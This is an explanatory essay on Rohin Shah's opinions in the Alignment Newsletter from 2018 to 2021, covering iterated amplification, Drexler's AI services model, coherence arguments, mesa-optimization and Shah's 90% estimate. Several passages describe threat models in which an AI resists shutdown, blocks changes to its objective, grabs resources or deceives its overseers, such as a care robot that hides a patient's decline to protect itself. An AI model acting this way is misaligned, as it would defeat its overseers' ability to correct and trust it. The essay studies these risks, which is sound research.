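# Rohin Shah's Opinions in the Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2021

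## The newsletter and its signed opinions

The Alignment Newsletter was an email publication, weekly for most of its life, about research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. Rohin Shah started it in 2018 as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote most of it. He was working at the AI company DeepMind by the last numbered issue in 2022. Each issue summarized new papers and blog posts, and Shah added a comment, labeled as opinion, under many of the summaries. The comments record what he thought of his field's work as it came out.

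The newsletter started as an internal service at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley to which Shah belonged. At a CHAI seminar, somebody suggested that members take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah already did this for his own notes, so he offered to do all of it. He tested the format inside CHAI for just under two months, then sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test reader. An announcement brought in 139 more people within a week. A year later he had 889 subscribers, and in April 2021 he had 2,443. The figure had passed 2,600 by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Shah never fully worked out who his subscribers were. In 2019 he guessed that at most 100 to 200 of them were technical safety researchers or policy researchers.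 He picked 25 subscribers at random and found that he had met eight of them, and he mostly could not tell why the others had signed up.

In the first year Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue, or 700 to 800 hours in total, roughly half of which he would have spent reading and summarizing papers anyway. Richard Ngo began contributing summaries in September 2018 and Dan Hendrycks soon after. A year later CHAI announced, in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), that the team had eight active summarizers, that helpers could now get paid, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. By April 2021 nine people could in theory contribute, but more than half had stopped, and Shah was still writing most of the content.

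After issue 171, in January 2022, no issue appeared until 5 July, when Shah apologized for the hiatus and admitted that he had been a bit tired of writing the newsletter. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast* reproduces his note from the show notes of the audio edition. Issue 173 followed on 21 July and is the last in the index of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) on the web forum LessWrong.

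### One entry taken apart

An issue opened with a few highlights and sorted everything else under headings such as "Learning human intent" or "AI strategy and policy". A full entry listed a piece's title and authors, followed by a summary and an opinion. Many entries had no opinion, and some were only links.

In issue 149, in spring 2021, Shah explained how his summaries and opinions differed, after readers asked him to clarify his editorial policy. He wrote summaries that the authors would agree with, and used the opinions for what he believed, whether or not the authors did. He usually left claims he thought wrong out of a summary. If such a claim was central to the piece, he kept it and typically objected in the opinion, unless he had already made the point in an earlier issue or explaining it would take too long. So a claim in a summary with no objection in the opinion is weak evidence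 that Shah believed it.

Issue 13, of 2 July 2018, has a good short example. Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist, had left an AI safety workshop with a doubt about what he called mid-term safety work. This is technical work on the risks of future systems that are more powerful and more widely used than today's, such as how to specify rewards, prevent unwanted side effects, and keep a system under control. Many people who do this work assume that it will also help with superintelligent AI later. Gauthier thought this assumption ignored the chance that the technology would change before then.

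He used an analogy to New York in the 1890s, which had over a hundred thousand horses. Their manure threatened public health because it bred flies that helped spread typhoid. A sensible planner of the time would have seen two options, fewer horses or better cleaning, and would have focused on cleaning because the growing city needed its horses. Then the automobile arrived and the manure problem went away, but cars brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which nobody in the horse era could have prepared for.

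Gauthier saw a parallel to the horses in machine learning. He listed ideas that current safety work relies on, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), the split between training and deployment, and the notion that a system optimizes a distinct task at all. He expected most of them to be obsolete within decades. If so, researchers may be working on problems that will not exist, or their solutions to real problems may only work on today's kind of system. He called this the paradigmatic gap.

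Shah's summary mentioned the horses but left out the list. In a two-sentence opinion, he wrote that he worked almost exclusively on mid-term safety, "not because I disagree with this argument, but in spite of it." He thought there was a good chance that a paradigm shift would make any work he did useless for aligning superintelligent AI. He did it anyway because it seemed very important if powerful AI came soon, and those scenarios were easier to affect. He also knew of no other approach that was significantly more likely to be useful.

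Shah accepted Gauthier's argument and explained how he had placed his own bet. He did not use the rebuttal that some readers of Gauthier's draft had offered, that safety research might carry over from one paradigm to the next. Gauthier had conceded this for the most philosophical parts of the field but doubted it for mid-term work. Shah's response leaves open the question Gauthier most wanted people to discuss, whether the field as a whole should spread its bets more widely. Shah also said that his work would matter more if AI came soon, but he did not say that he expected it to.

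### The argument he kept opposing

Many of the opinions are hard to understand without knowing the argument Shah was reacting to. In 2019 he named his general opposition to what he called the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm of AI safety as the most salient example he could think of of a big idea he had repeated so often that readers might absorb it from him. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers were then working on the mathematics of idealized agents, such as how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or build a smarter successor that keeps the same goals. Yudkowsky has a reputation for pessimism, and Shah introduced him that way on the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022).

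The argument starts with a utility maximizer, an agent with a fixed function *U* that scores every possible outcome. It always takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose such an agent is far more capable than any human. Somebody has to write *U* down or get the machine to learn it, and what people care about is too complicated to get exactly right. A small error in *U* may do little harm in a weak system, but a strong system searches through many more options, which changes which outcomes are likely. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, illustrated this with a bell curve. If you draw a million samples and keep the largest, it will almost certainly be at least four standard deviations above the mean, although a single draw almost never is. Similarly, a plan that scores very high only because *U* is slightly wrong may be one in a million, and a powerful enough search will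 find it.

The argument continues that, whatever *U* rewards, the agent will usually get more of it by staying switched on, by stopping people from changing its objective, and by acquiring money, energy and computers. People in the field call these convergent instrumental subgoals because they are means to an end and almost any final goal leads to them. Humans who want to switch the agent off, or who need the same resources, are then in its way even if it bears them no malice, and the argument assumes it is smarter than they are. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe the basic worry that a system with superhuman capacities could use them for any kind of goal, and that some goals might require destroying humanity, whether by intent or by accident. This is why people talk about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the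 future's value.

You can reject this argument in several places. For example, you might agree that a powerful maximizer with a bad *U* would be a disaster but doubt that anyone will build a maximizer. This was one of Shah's own doubts from early on.

### How far to trust the opinions

In his retrospective on the first year, Shah wrote that the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He reasoned that people write papers about ideas they think are important, so papers tend to be optimistic about those ideas, and a researcher who didn't do the work can put the results in context. However, in a 2021 survey with 66 responses, readers rated the opinions slightly lower than the ordinary summaries, at 3.95 out of 5 compared with 4.27.

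The opinions are a slanted record of what Shah thought, because he decided at the outset to avoid strong criticism of any particular piece of research. He included his strong critiques in a version of the newsletter for CHAI and removed them from the version everyone else received. He didn't want to alienate people, and he didn't trust his first impressions. If he disliked a paper, he thought there was about a 90% chance that he would like it better after talking to its authors. In 2021 he similarly said that his opinion of a paper he felt lukewarm about almost always rose after such a talk. He also acknowledged that he might give wrong impressions by not saying everything he believed. Open disagreement in the newsletter is therefore stronger evidence of his views than praise or silence, because he published it despite his own rule.

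Another of his reasons was the danger of an information cascade. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so they could all come to believe something because Shah wrote it, then take each other's agreement as further evidence and become far too confident. Shah wasn't very worried, because the newsletter covered so much that a single idea would probably get lost. The big idea he had pushed hardest also did not seem to have won over the field, since the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm was still quite prevalent among researchers. That is a fair point about 2019, but it only shows that he had not persuaded all his readers. Where other researchers did end up agreeing with Shah, their agreement may not count as independent support for him.

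Readers rarely corrected Shah. In the first year he got a comment on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks, not counting those from one colleague at CHAI. He sometimes published readers' corrections. In *Alignment Newsletter #23* (2018), he returned to his earlier suggestion that adding noise might stop people from reconstructing a model from explanations of its outputs. Smitha Milli, whose paper he had been discussing, had pointed out that her experiments already included a noisy method and that the reconstruction still worked. Shah reported this and said he didn't know exactly what to think.

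Shah put much more thought into some opinions than others, and he usually said so. In one issue he commented on a paper he had skimmed for five minutes. In issue 13 he disagreed with an essay by Abram Demski and added that he most likely didn't understand it. In issue 31 he warned that two of his opinions on the theory of agents were ramblings about topics he hadn't thought about much. These opinions deserve less weight than his comments on learning what humans want, the subject of his own research.

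Not all the opinions are Shah's, so a quotation from the newsletter with no name attached could easily be someone else's. In the early issues, including 11, 13 and 23, the label is "My opinion". By issue 31, in early November 2018, it is "Rohin's opinion". The label changed somewhere in the eight issues after issue 23, which is dated 10 September, probably because Ngo and Hendrycks joined around then and "my" no longer made clear whose opinion it was. Issue 31 already has several comments under "Richard's opinion", and later issues have "Sudhanshu's opinion" and "Zach's opinion". Sometimes two people commented on the same piece. Under one forecast about language models in late 2021, Sudhanshu found the estimates broadly in line with his own intuitions, and Shah, just below, said he would make them a bit longer.

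A change in what Shah chose to cover is the hardest thing to allow for. At first he tried to summarize most of the good work in a small set of subfields, especially reward learning, in which a system infers its objective from human behavior or feedback. In his *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* (2021), he said he had become more selective and now picked articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. In issue 149 he also said he wanted a piece to offer something conceptually new, with decent evidence that it was true or useful. He chose highlights by whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading them, rather than by how good or important they were. He told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work.

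He linked the new selectiveness to his views having stabilized, which he wrote in 2021 had happened shortly after the first retrospective (April 2019). At the time of that retrospective, he had been in AI safety for a year and a half, everything still felt confusing, and his views seemed to change wildly every couple of months. Since then he had been filling in the details of a fairly firm framework.

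This is Shah's own recollection, and his selection of what to read makes it harder to check, because if you mostly read what fits your framework, your comments will look steady whether or not the framework is sound. But it has some support from 2019, when a reader asked whether the things he picked out as important still seemed so a year later. Shah replied that his opinions were getting more stable, mainly because he had been new to the field when he began. In 2021 he said he still felt good about what he had said in an August 2019 interview, though he might frame it differently. If the same interview had taken place in August 2018, he doubted that he would have endorsed it even one year later.

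## 2018 to spring 2019: iterated amplification, AI services and unsettled views

In the summer of 2018 Shah was in general "not optimistic about solving alignment". He said so in passing in issue 13, while commenting on a post by Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant argued that a powerful search turns one-in-a-million flaws into likely outcomes, so strong optimization calls for the kind of deep understanding mathematicians look for. Shah wrote that he thought he agreed, with a question mark, and that overall he was pretty confused. He accepted the argument in the case of a superintelligence vastly smarter than humans. But he also noted that humans optimize against each other all the time and still keep each other in check fairly well, without deeply understanding how humans work. He thought people could perhaps maintain this as AI systems got more powerful, one step at a time.

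Two weeks earlier, in *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (2018), Shah covered a post by Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety. Wei Dai described a team of humans and AIs that keeps building new AIs and adding them to the team, while making sure that each addition leaves the team aligned. Shah had already been calling this idea the "induction hammer", after proof by induction, which shows that the first case holds and that whenever one case holds, the next does too. Here the first case is a team of humans. He had used the idea a lot, mostly to ask which properties of a system would best survive from one step to the next.

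Two more opinions in issue 13 fit poorly with his pessimism. One concerned an essay defending MIRI's interest in proofs. The essay argued that an AI that rewrites itself can't just search hard for problems with a proposed change and go ahead if it finds none, but needs a proof, under reasonable assumptions, that the change is good. Shah replied that this assumes an AI with an explicit utility function, which a bad change might push in a random direction. He didn't expect powerful AI to work that way. He thought a bad change would probably make the system worse at its job but leave it competent enough to notice and undo the change. He noted that programs trained by reinforcement learning often do fairly well despite serious bugs. His public example was OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that had started to beat amateurs at the video game Dota. This is weak evidence, since a bug in a game-playing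 program can't show what would happen in a system able to rewrite itself. Shah made an exception for subprocesses that work against the rest of the system and exploit its bugs, which he thought needed separate research.

The other opinion was on a research agenda by Vadim Kosoy, who wanted a mathematical theory of intelligence with provable limits on how badly an AI could do. One reason to want such guarantees is that humanity may get only one try. Shah thought this unlikely and mostly ignored those scenarios, partly because they seemed much less tractable. He agreed that the stakes were high enough to justify rigor, but thought there was not enough time for this much rigor.

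Shah already rejected two of the usual reasons for pessimism, that powerful AI will be a maximizer and that nobody will get to correct mistakes, but he was still pessimistic and didn't explain why.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, a training method from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, worked much like the induction hammer. He wanted to train AI on tasks that people can neither do nor judge, such as designing a transit system. The method relies on people usually being able to split a hard question into slightly easier ones.

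Suppose you want to know how many stops apart two subway stations are, on a map too big to take in at once. You start with a weak model that only knows which stations are next to each other, and you give a person many copies of it. For each station on the map, she asks one copy how far it is from the start and another how far it is from the end, then adds the two numbers and keeps the smallest total. This is the amplification step, and it lets her find the distance between stations up to two stops apart, which the model alone could not do. Next, a new model trains on her answers until it can give them directly, which Christiano calls distillation. She repeats the process with copies of the new model and can now find distances of up to four stops. The limit doubles every round, so after ten rounds the model can handle 1,024 stops, while the person has only had to add and compare numbers.

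Christiano and his coauthors tested the method on simple problems of this type, such as finding distances between points in a network. They used a program in place of the human so they could run experiments quickly and check the answers. The method matched ordinary supervised learning, where the model trains on the correct answers, and needed only slightly more training steps. This is good evidence that the loop works when someone already knows how to split the task. The research organization Ought was studying whether people could split up harder problems, such as math puzzles and fact-checking.

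For the final model to be aligned, several conditions must hold in every round. The person and her copies must together still be trying to do what she wants, so her way of splitting a question must not create a subquestion that sets off harmful reasoning. The new model must learn her behavior and keep it on questions unlike the ones it trained on. She must know enough about how the model reached its answers to catch bad ones. Small errors must also not accumulate over the rounds. Christiano thought they would tend to shrink, because an AI that understands its overseer well enough to want to help her correct it, a property he called corrigibility, will also want to fix its remaining mistakes about what she wants. Shah really liked this account and thought iterated amplification could plausibly produce corrigible behavior.

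In issue 34, in late 2018, he gave other reasons for liking the method. He wrote that trying to give an AI exactly the right goal requires an extremely intelligent overseer to check it, but an overseer who only has to approve or reject actions may need to be just slightly smarter than the AI. You could then start with a human and a weak system, and improve both together. He preferred this back-and-forth to a more abstract version in which a person endlessly consults copies of herself. The abstract version was probably easier to analyze, but he thought it was much easier to control an AI if you could give it constant feedback.

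Two issues later, Shah gave a key reason for his optimism about iterated amplification. He thought well-honed human intuition almost always beats a short stretch of explicit reasoning, so a method that could only copy short reasoning would lose to ordinary trained networks. But in iterated amplification, a model ends up imitating a tree of reasoning that grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and he thought human intuition itself might result from a similar process. His optimism was about whether the method could produce capable systems, and he had not taken back what he said in July about alignment as a whole.

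His main doubt was whether the overseer could see enough to judge the AI's work. Christiano gave the example of an AI that has to draw original artwork. It could copy an existing picture with small changes, and an overseer who sees only the result might not notice, even if she is smarter than the AI. Shah thought this was a major issue, and in early 2019 he called it the strongest argument he knew that a solution to alignment must include transparency, meaning ways to look inside a model. His support for iterated amplification therefore depended on progress in transparency research.

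Shah judged two related proposals by comparing them with amplification. One was debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human picks the winner. He pictured amplification and debate as working on the same tree of arguments, in which each argument rests on smaller considerations. In amplification, the AI learns to take arguments apart and put them together throughout the tree, while in debate the human evaluates only one path through it.

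Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling. A model learns from human ratings what counts as a good result, and a second system is trained to produce results that the model scores highly. If a result is too hard for people to rate, they first train simpler assistants in the same way to help them. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, they could use one assistant to summarize the plot and another to assess the prose. Shah found this less recursive than the name suggests, because summarizing a plot is a different kind of task from writing a novel, whereas a subquestion in amplification is still a question. He also couldn't see how to train an AI to teach children math this way, because the method needs results quickly and teaching takes days or months to produce anything to rate. These points made him a bit less optimistic about the proposal. He also disliked reward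 functions in general because people find them unintuitive to work with, and suspected he would prefer agents that work directly with natural language.

### Whether a smart AI must pursue goals

During the same winter, Shah was writing a series of posts on value learning, in which he developed his doubt about maximizers. Many people in the field thought mathematics settled the matter. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap, it can lose three cents and end up with the fruit it started with. Coherence arguments generalize from cases like this, and are meant to show that an agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it maximizes expected utility. On this view, a superintelligence would notice any loss that we could notice, and fix it if it was worth fixing. We should therefore expect it to look like a utility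 maximizer, and many people agree that utility maximizers are dangerous.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah objected to the last step. Take any agent and write down its policy, meaning the action *a* it would take after every possible history *h*. Then define a utility function:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

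The agent scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaves differently scores less. So the agent perfectly maximizes *U*, whatever it does. A machine that blinks a light forever is also a utility maximizer in this sense, and it has no use for money or computers. If every possible behavior maximizes some utility function, you learn nothing about an AI's behavior from hearing that it maximizes one. To conclude that the AI is dangerous, you also have to assume that it cares about how the world turns out.

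Shah accepted that people might build an AI with goals, and in his next post he went through reasons why. One is that humans have goals and will want AI to help achieve them. He somewhat agreed, but thought this only shows that the human and the AI together should be goal-directed. Another is that an AI with goals can outperform humans. He mostly agreed, but thought other designs might do so too. These are economic arguments, which may be good but are less conclusive than a theorem.

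One reviewer accepted the mathematics but objected that Yudkowsky had claimed only that *if* an agent has goals, it must maximize expected utility. Shah answered that readers came away with a stronger claim, whether or not anyone had intended it. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that coherence still pushes AI toward having goals. Her title is compatible with his, since a push is weaker than an implication. In a more recent comment, another critic pointed out that training would weed out strange preferences like those in Shah's construction, because developers reward AI for results. That is a good reason to expect goals, but it relies on how people train AI, and Shah had denied only that the theorems were enough by themselves. EJT (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went further than Shah and denied that there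 are any theorems of the kind people cite.

Shah kept the argument but changed his forecast. About a year after the post, he said that when he wrote the series, he didn't think simply scaling up deep reinforcement learning would lead to AGI. He now thought this was more likely, and so he also thought it more likely that powerful AI would have goals. He added that he certainly no longer believed, if he ever had, that the best way to solve alignment was to build AI without goals.

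A more general disagreement lay behind this one. In *Realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo (2018) named a mindset that he found common in the community around LessWrong, roughly the belief that rational thought has a simple, correct theory that can be discovered. Ngo was skeptical of this belief. Shah covered the essay in issue 25, and later said that he agreed with most of Ngo's positions and didn't think anyone would find the one true algorithm for planning. If Shah is right, theorems about ideal agents may not be much help in understanding the AI that people actually build, which helps explain why he was unenthusiastic about MIRI's mathematics. This doesn't settle whether that work is valuable. One critic of Ngo's essay said that giving up realism would hardly change their view of MIRI-style research.

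### Comprehensive AI Services

Shah ended his case against relying on goals by listing some alternatives, including AI that learns and follows human norms and AI that provides bounded services. That post is dated 7 January 2019 on the EA Forum. A day later, he published a summary of a 210-page report on AI services by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology.

Drexler starts from how people build AI now, by choosing a task and training a system to do it. He calls such a system a service, which delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would be a service, even though it needs to know a lot about history and science. Building AI is also a set of tasks, so services will gradually take it over, speeding up progress without any single AI rewriting itself. One of the services creates new services, so the collection can eventually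 do any task. Drexler therefore calls the model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). We would get everything an AGI could do before anyone built an AGI agent.

Drexler expected this to be safer. A translation service that only has to finish a page gains nothing from a long-term plan to acquire resources. Services also pass information to each other through defined channels, so people can monitor what each one receives and which others it calls on. He did not think safety was guaranteed, because a system of services could still take catastrophic actions or start to behave like an agent.

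Shah wrote in the newsletter that he was glad to see the report published because it had informed his views for a long time. He broadly accepted it, with "a few nitpicks". The report had circulated privately as a draft, and Wei Dai later said that the post behind the induction hammer was partly a response to it. Drexler may therefore have influenced Shah's doubts about maximizers in July 2018. Shah was still unsure how CAIS should change anyone's research. Learning people's preferences and recursive reward modeling seemed useful in Drexler's world too, since people would still have to tell each service what they want.

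Shah put the nitpicks in his longer summary, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler had argued that a service can be extremely good at a task without learning anything new while it runs. Shah replied that people worry about systems that do keep learning, or that make plans, after training. He also disagreed with Drexler's claim that a single general agent would not be worth building. Shah thought deep learning pointed the other way, because in vision and language, one network trained on the whole task had beaten systems that people assembled from parts. He expected services to come first, because structured systems work sooner and with less computing power, but he thought a single AGI would do better at most tasks once people could build one. This objection is more than a nitpick, because if Shah is right, Drexler's safer world is only a stage on the way to the one Drexler hoped to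 avoid.

A few weeks later he used a driving experiment to explain this view. Rohan Choudhury, Gokul Swamy and colleagues had compared ways for a robot car to predict a human driver. One method assumed that the driver was roughly pursuing some unknown goal and inferred the goal. Another trained a neural network to predict the driver's actions without that assumption. The first method needed less data, but the second overtook it once there was enough. Shah thought that, for a similar reason, the first powerful AI systems would be modular, and integrated ones would replace them as data and computing power grew. The experiment illustrates his view well, but it is only one result from one driving task.

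Ngo published the main criticism, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on 12 January. He expected services to replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a superhuman AGI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a single agent. For example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind to write his comments, and he couldn't see how to divide that between services. He thought this was probably a problem for iterated amplification too, though a smaller one. He also expected companies to remove people from decisions, because they would have little reason to keep a chief executive who could no longer improve on an AI's advice.

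Shah's answer was that people could stay in charge without giving up much. He compared this to using Google Maps, whose directions he basically always followed while checking that they weren't taking him down a closed road. That check works because a driver can see that a road is closed, but a bad business strategy from a superhuman adviser may be much harder to spot.

He found Wei Dai's objection harder to answer. Wei Dai asked why somebody wouldn't simply connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and get a dangerous agent almost as soon as the services existed. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that long-term planning would be especially hard to build, and felt that a dangerous plan would be easier to deal with than a dangerous planner, but said he couldn't really explain either view. He ended up agreeing that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

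The first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, came out a month after Drexler's report. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models, large general models that people adapt to many tasks. Its author had come away from the report picturing developers training a separate model from scratch for each task.

Drexler revisited the report in 2023. He thought its abstract model still fit quite well, since people were using language models as services, but he admitted that he had imagined specialized systems and that the technology had developed very differently from what he anticipated. He had argued that a single general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He now wrote that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened this argument, and that people would probably build general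 agents even though he still saw no good reason to. This supports Shah's objection that integrated systems would win. The order Shah predicted fits less well, because the general model arrived before anything like a comprehensive set of separate services.

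## Mid-2019 to spring 2020: mesa-optimization, takeoff speed and the 90% estimate

Shah expected single trained networks to overtake Drexler's services eventually, so it mattered what training might produce inside such a network. In mid-2019, Evan Hubinger and several coauthors argued that training could produce a second optimizer, which they called a mesa-optimizer, with a goal the developers never chose. Shah covered the idea in issue 58 under the title "Mesa optimization: what it is, and why we should care".

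### Optimizers inside trained networks

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, interviewed Shah about AI risk on 6 August 2019. In the transcript, *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he explained mesa-optimization with an example from a summary he had already written. In the example, a computer searches through a huge number of programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. It first finds programs made of rules of thumb, such as taking the center square if it is empty, completing a line that already has two in a row, and blocking the opponent from doing the same. If the search goes on long enough, it finds minimax, which plays out every possible continuation to the end and picks the move that does best against the strongest replies. Minimax never loses, and it is itself a search, so the original search has found a program that does its own searching.

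In machine learning, the outer search is usually gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, as measured by a loss function. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger divided alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means getting the loss function to match what people want, and inner alignment means getting the trained model's goal to match the loss function. The goals match in the tic-tac-toe case, because minimax searches for winning moves and the outer search rewarded winning. Shah's example of a mismatch was evolution, which selected humans for reproducing, though humans mostly care about other things.

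In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger and his coauthors had noted that simple rules can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training doesn't need to produce a mesa-optimizer for it, whereas human survival on the savanna did seem to benefit from one. Shah's tic-tac-toe example explains the concept well, but you wouldn't expect training on the game to produce a mesa-optimizer in practice.

Shah expected AGI to contain a mesa-optimizer if it came from current techniques. He thought gradient descent was nearly as crude as evolution and needed far more data than people do. In his view, for a network to learn as efficiently as a human, gradient descent would have to build a better learning method inside it, as evolution built human brains. He added that he didn't think the original paper made this claim.

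He still worried less than Hubinger's group, whose paper he called very pessimistic. The classic argument for AI risk treats a system's goal and its intelligence as separate parts. Shah expected a mesa-optimizer to lack that separation and to be a mishmash of heuristics that had worked in training. He compared it to humans, who only sort of pursue convergent instrumental subgoals and can be quite easy to talk into wanting something else. He agreed that a mesa-optimizer might stay competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal. But its being less likely to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals seemed more important to him, though he admitted that he had no strong argument for this.

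Daniel Filan, a colleague at CHAI, thought the mishmash made things worse. If a system keeps its goal in one place, you can examine the goal and replace it, which is much harder if the goal is spread over a thousand heuristics. Shah replied that the classic argument also assumes that the agents people build are optimizing some objective, and that his point counted against that assumption. He was attacking an argument for danger and had not shown that a mishmash is safe. He also expected good enough heuristics to be capable of very long-term planning, so a mishmash could still do a lot of damage.

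Shah used the term loosely, which confused some of his readers. In a later draft of a newsletter opinion, he wrote that most powerful AI systems were very unlikely to be optimizers as the original paper defined them, but that he expected their abilities to carry over to new situations better than their goals. One reader concluded that Shah didn't expect mesa-optimizers at all. Another was surprised, because Shah had said in a comment that AGI built with deep learning would contain them.

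His numbers have a similar problem. In the interview, he gave about a 50% chance of AGI within 20 years, a 30 to 40% chance of AGI within 20 years by roughly current techniques, and a 70% chance of a mesa-optimizer if that happened. The last two figures give a 21 to 28% chance of a mesa-optimizer within 20 years. In issue 80, about five months later, the 30 to 40% reads more like the chance that AGI would use current techniques *if* it arrived in time. On that reading, the chance of AGI by current techniques within 20 years is 15 to 20% (50% times 30 to 40%), and the chance of a mesa-optimizer is only about 11 to 14%.

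The transcript is the better guide to what he meant in August, because it has his original wording. But elsewhere in issue 80, Shah gave about a 30% chance, with no deadline, that small variations on current techniques with vastly more data and computing power would lead to AGI. That fits only the very bottom of the transcript's range, unless he meant something narrower by "small variations". He didn't hold these numbers firmly. When an interviewer pointed out that his story needed enough computing power to imitate what evolution did, he said he had no good reason to believe there would be enough and that maybe he should lower his estimates a bit. He also said he would expect AGI later if evolution turned out to have built a lot of knowledge into babies' brains.

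### The 90% estimate

A year after describing himself as not optimistic about solving alignment, Shah told AI Impacts there was about a 90% chance of things going well without any more work by longtermists. These statements aren't about quite the same thing, since people might avoid disaster without solving alignment in general, but he sounded much more hopeful. He was imagining that the AI safety field vanished but its existing work and other conscientious AI researchers remained. He first said 80 to 90%, then said that 90% felt way too confident but was still closer to what he believed. He later commented that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, but probably not 70% or 99%.

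His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. AI systems would then fail in survivable ways first, and researchers would learn from those failures. He thought that an AI would almost certainly have to deceive people to cause extinction, because otherwise they would notice and switch it off. He would be very surprised if nobody had caught a weaker system trying to deceive people before that.

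Shah knew that many of his colleagues would object that developers fix the symptoms of a problem and carry on. He offered fairness as a counterexample, because a great deal of research followed once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. He thought companies were right to keep using the systems in the meantime because the benefits outweighed the harm. But his argument depends on researchers solving a problem before they deploy the next system, and the example shows only that they respond to it.

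In the comments on issue 80, a reader brought up an Uber self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian. Its developers had programmed it not to take evasive action after it detected an imminent collision, apparently because it could not tell safe situations from dangerous ones well enough. Shah agreed that this was evidence against his position. The same reader thought that only a disaster like Chernobyl would change how AI researchers work, and that an AI able to cause one might be almost able to cause extinction. Shah thought something much smaller would be enough, such as a care robot that pretends its patients are fine to protect itself, until one of them dies.

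The reader then linked to a study of a real health-care algorithm that had made poor decisions about who should get extra care because it had the wrong objective. Shah hadn't heard of it. He now said that people would take the problem more seriously if they believed AGI was near and saw an AI deliberately cause harm that it knew nobody wanted. This warning is much more specific than the one he had started with, and it may come late.

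Filan expected people to notice deception early, but his subtler worry was that they might wrongly believe they had fixed it, and only one team needs to make that mistake. Shah answered that society is usually cautious and that shareholders, governments and colleagues constrain whoever runs a big project. He thought he and Filan disagreed about how likely such a mistake was, though maybe not by much.

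Shah's next reason was that AI would get easier to understand as it got more powerful. An image classifier trained on a narrow task picks up odd features, and he joked about one that detects "lemon tennis balls". A system trained on a wide range of tasks should need the concepts people use, such as three-dimensional space, causes and deception. Researchers could already find the image that most excites a neuron, and he imagined them one day finding one that responds when one person in a conversation is deceiving another. Filan pointed out that an honest AI would also have a concept of deception, so finding the neuron wouldn't tell you whether the AI planned to deceive you. Shah agreed, and said he was only explaining why the task might be easier than it looks. He called this reason a lot sketchier than the one about gradual progress.

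The mishmash argument came last. In issue 80 he played down both of these reasons and wrote that he hadn't emphasized enough that most of his optimism came from "outside view type considerations". He meant that there would be warning signs that machine learning researchers wouldn't ignore, and that the arguments for AI risk weren't watertight. He now treated his technical disagreements with pessimists mostly as examples of how things could turn out fine. So his estimate depended little on his views about neural networks, and evidence that researchers ignore warnings should have changed it.

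The 90% covers only the risk from AI systems that pursue goals of their own against humans, and Shah asked AI Impacts to add a note saying so. It excludes misuse and a scenario he considered entirely possible, in which people gradually hand over the economy to AI until they have no real say in it, without any AI deceiving them. Wei Dai complained that it was an overstatement to write in the title of issue 80 that "AI risk" might be solved without longtermists. Shah replied that most people understand "AI risk" in the narrow sense, and that he was optimistic about the other risks too, though mainly because he trusted society to coordinate. He declined to give a general figure for those risks, saying his answer could be anywhere from almost zero to over 90% depending on how people's "actual" values were defined.

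Another reader thought a 10% chance of existential catastrophe was enormous and found it strange to present that as good news. Shah did not dispute its size. He thought an altruistic society would keep the risk well below 1%, and said this gap was why he worked on alignment. But he claimed that longtermists overestimated the danger. If the true figure is around 10%, and even that estimate is not robust, some of them might do more good working on pandemics or global governance.

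### Three other optimists

Issue 80 covered three more interviews by AI Impacts, with Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and Adam Gleave, another PhD student at CHAI. AI Impacts had been looking for people who expected AI safety to work out by default, so the interviewees' agreement with Shah is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed.

Christiano estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%, and thought a concerted effort could halve this. He argued that few things can be that bad, because otherwise the future would have no expected value left. Several readers thought this was a mistake. One defense was that a world with a hundred such dangers keeps only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its value, or about 0.003%, so nearly all the value you could protect is in worlds with fewer dangers. But this is a reason to act as if you live in one of the safer worlds,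 not evidence that you do. One reader compared it to falling from a 90-story building, where most of the value is in the cases with a net below, but there probably isn't one.

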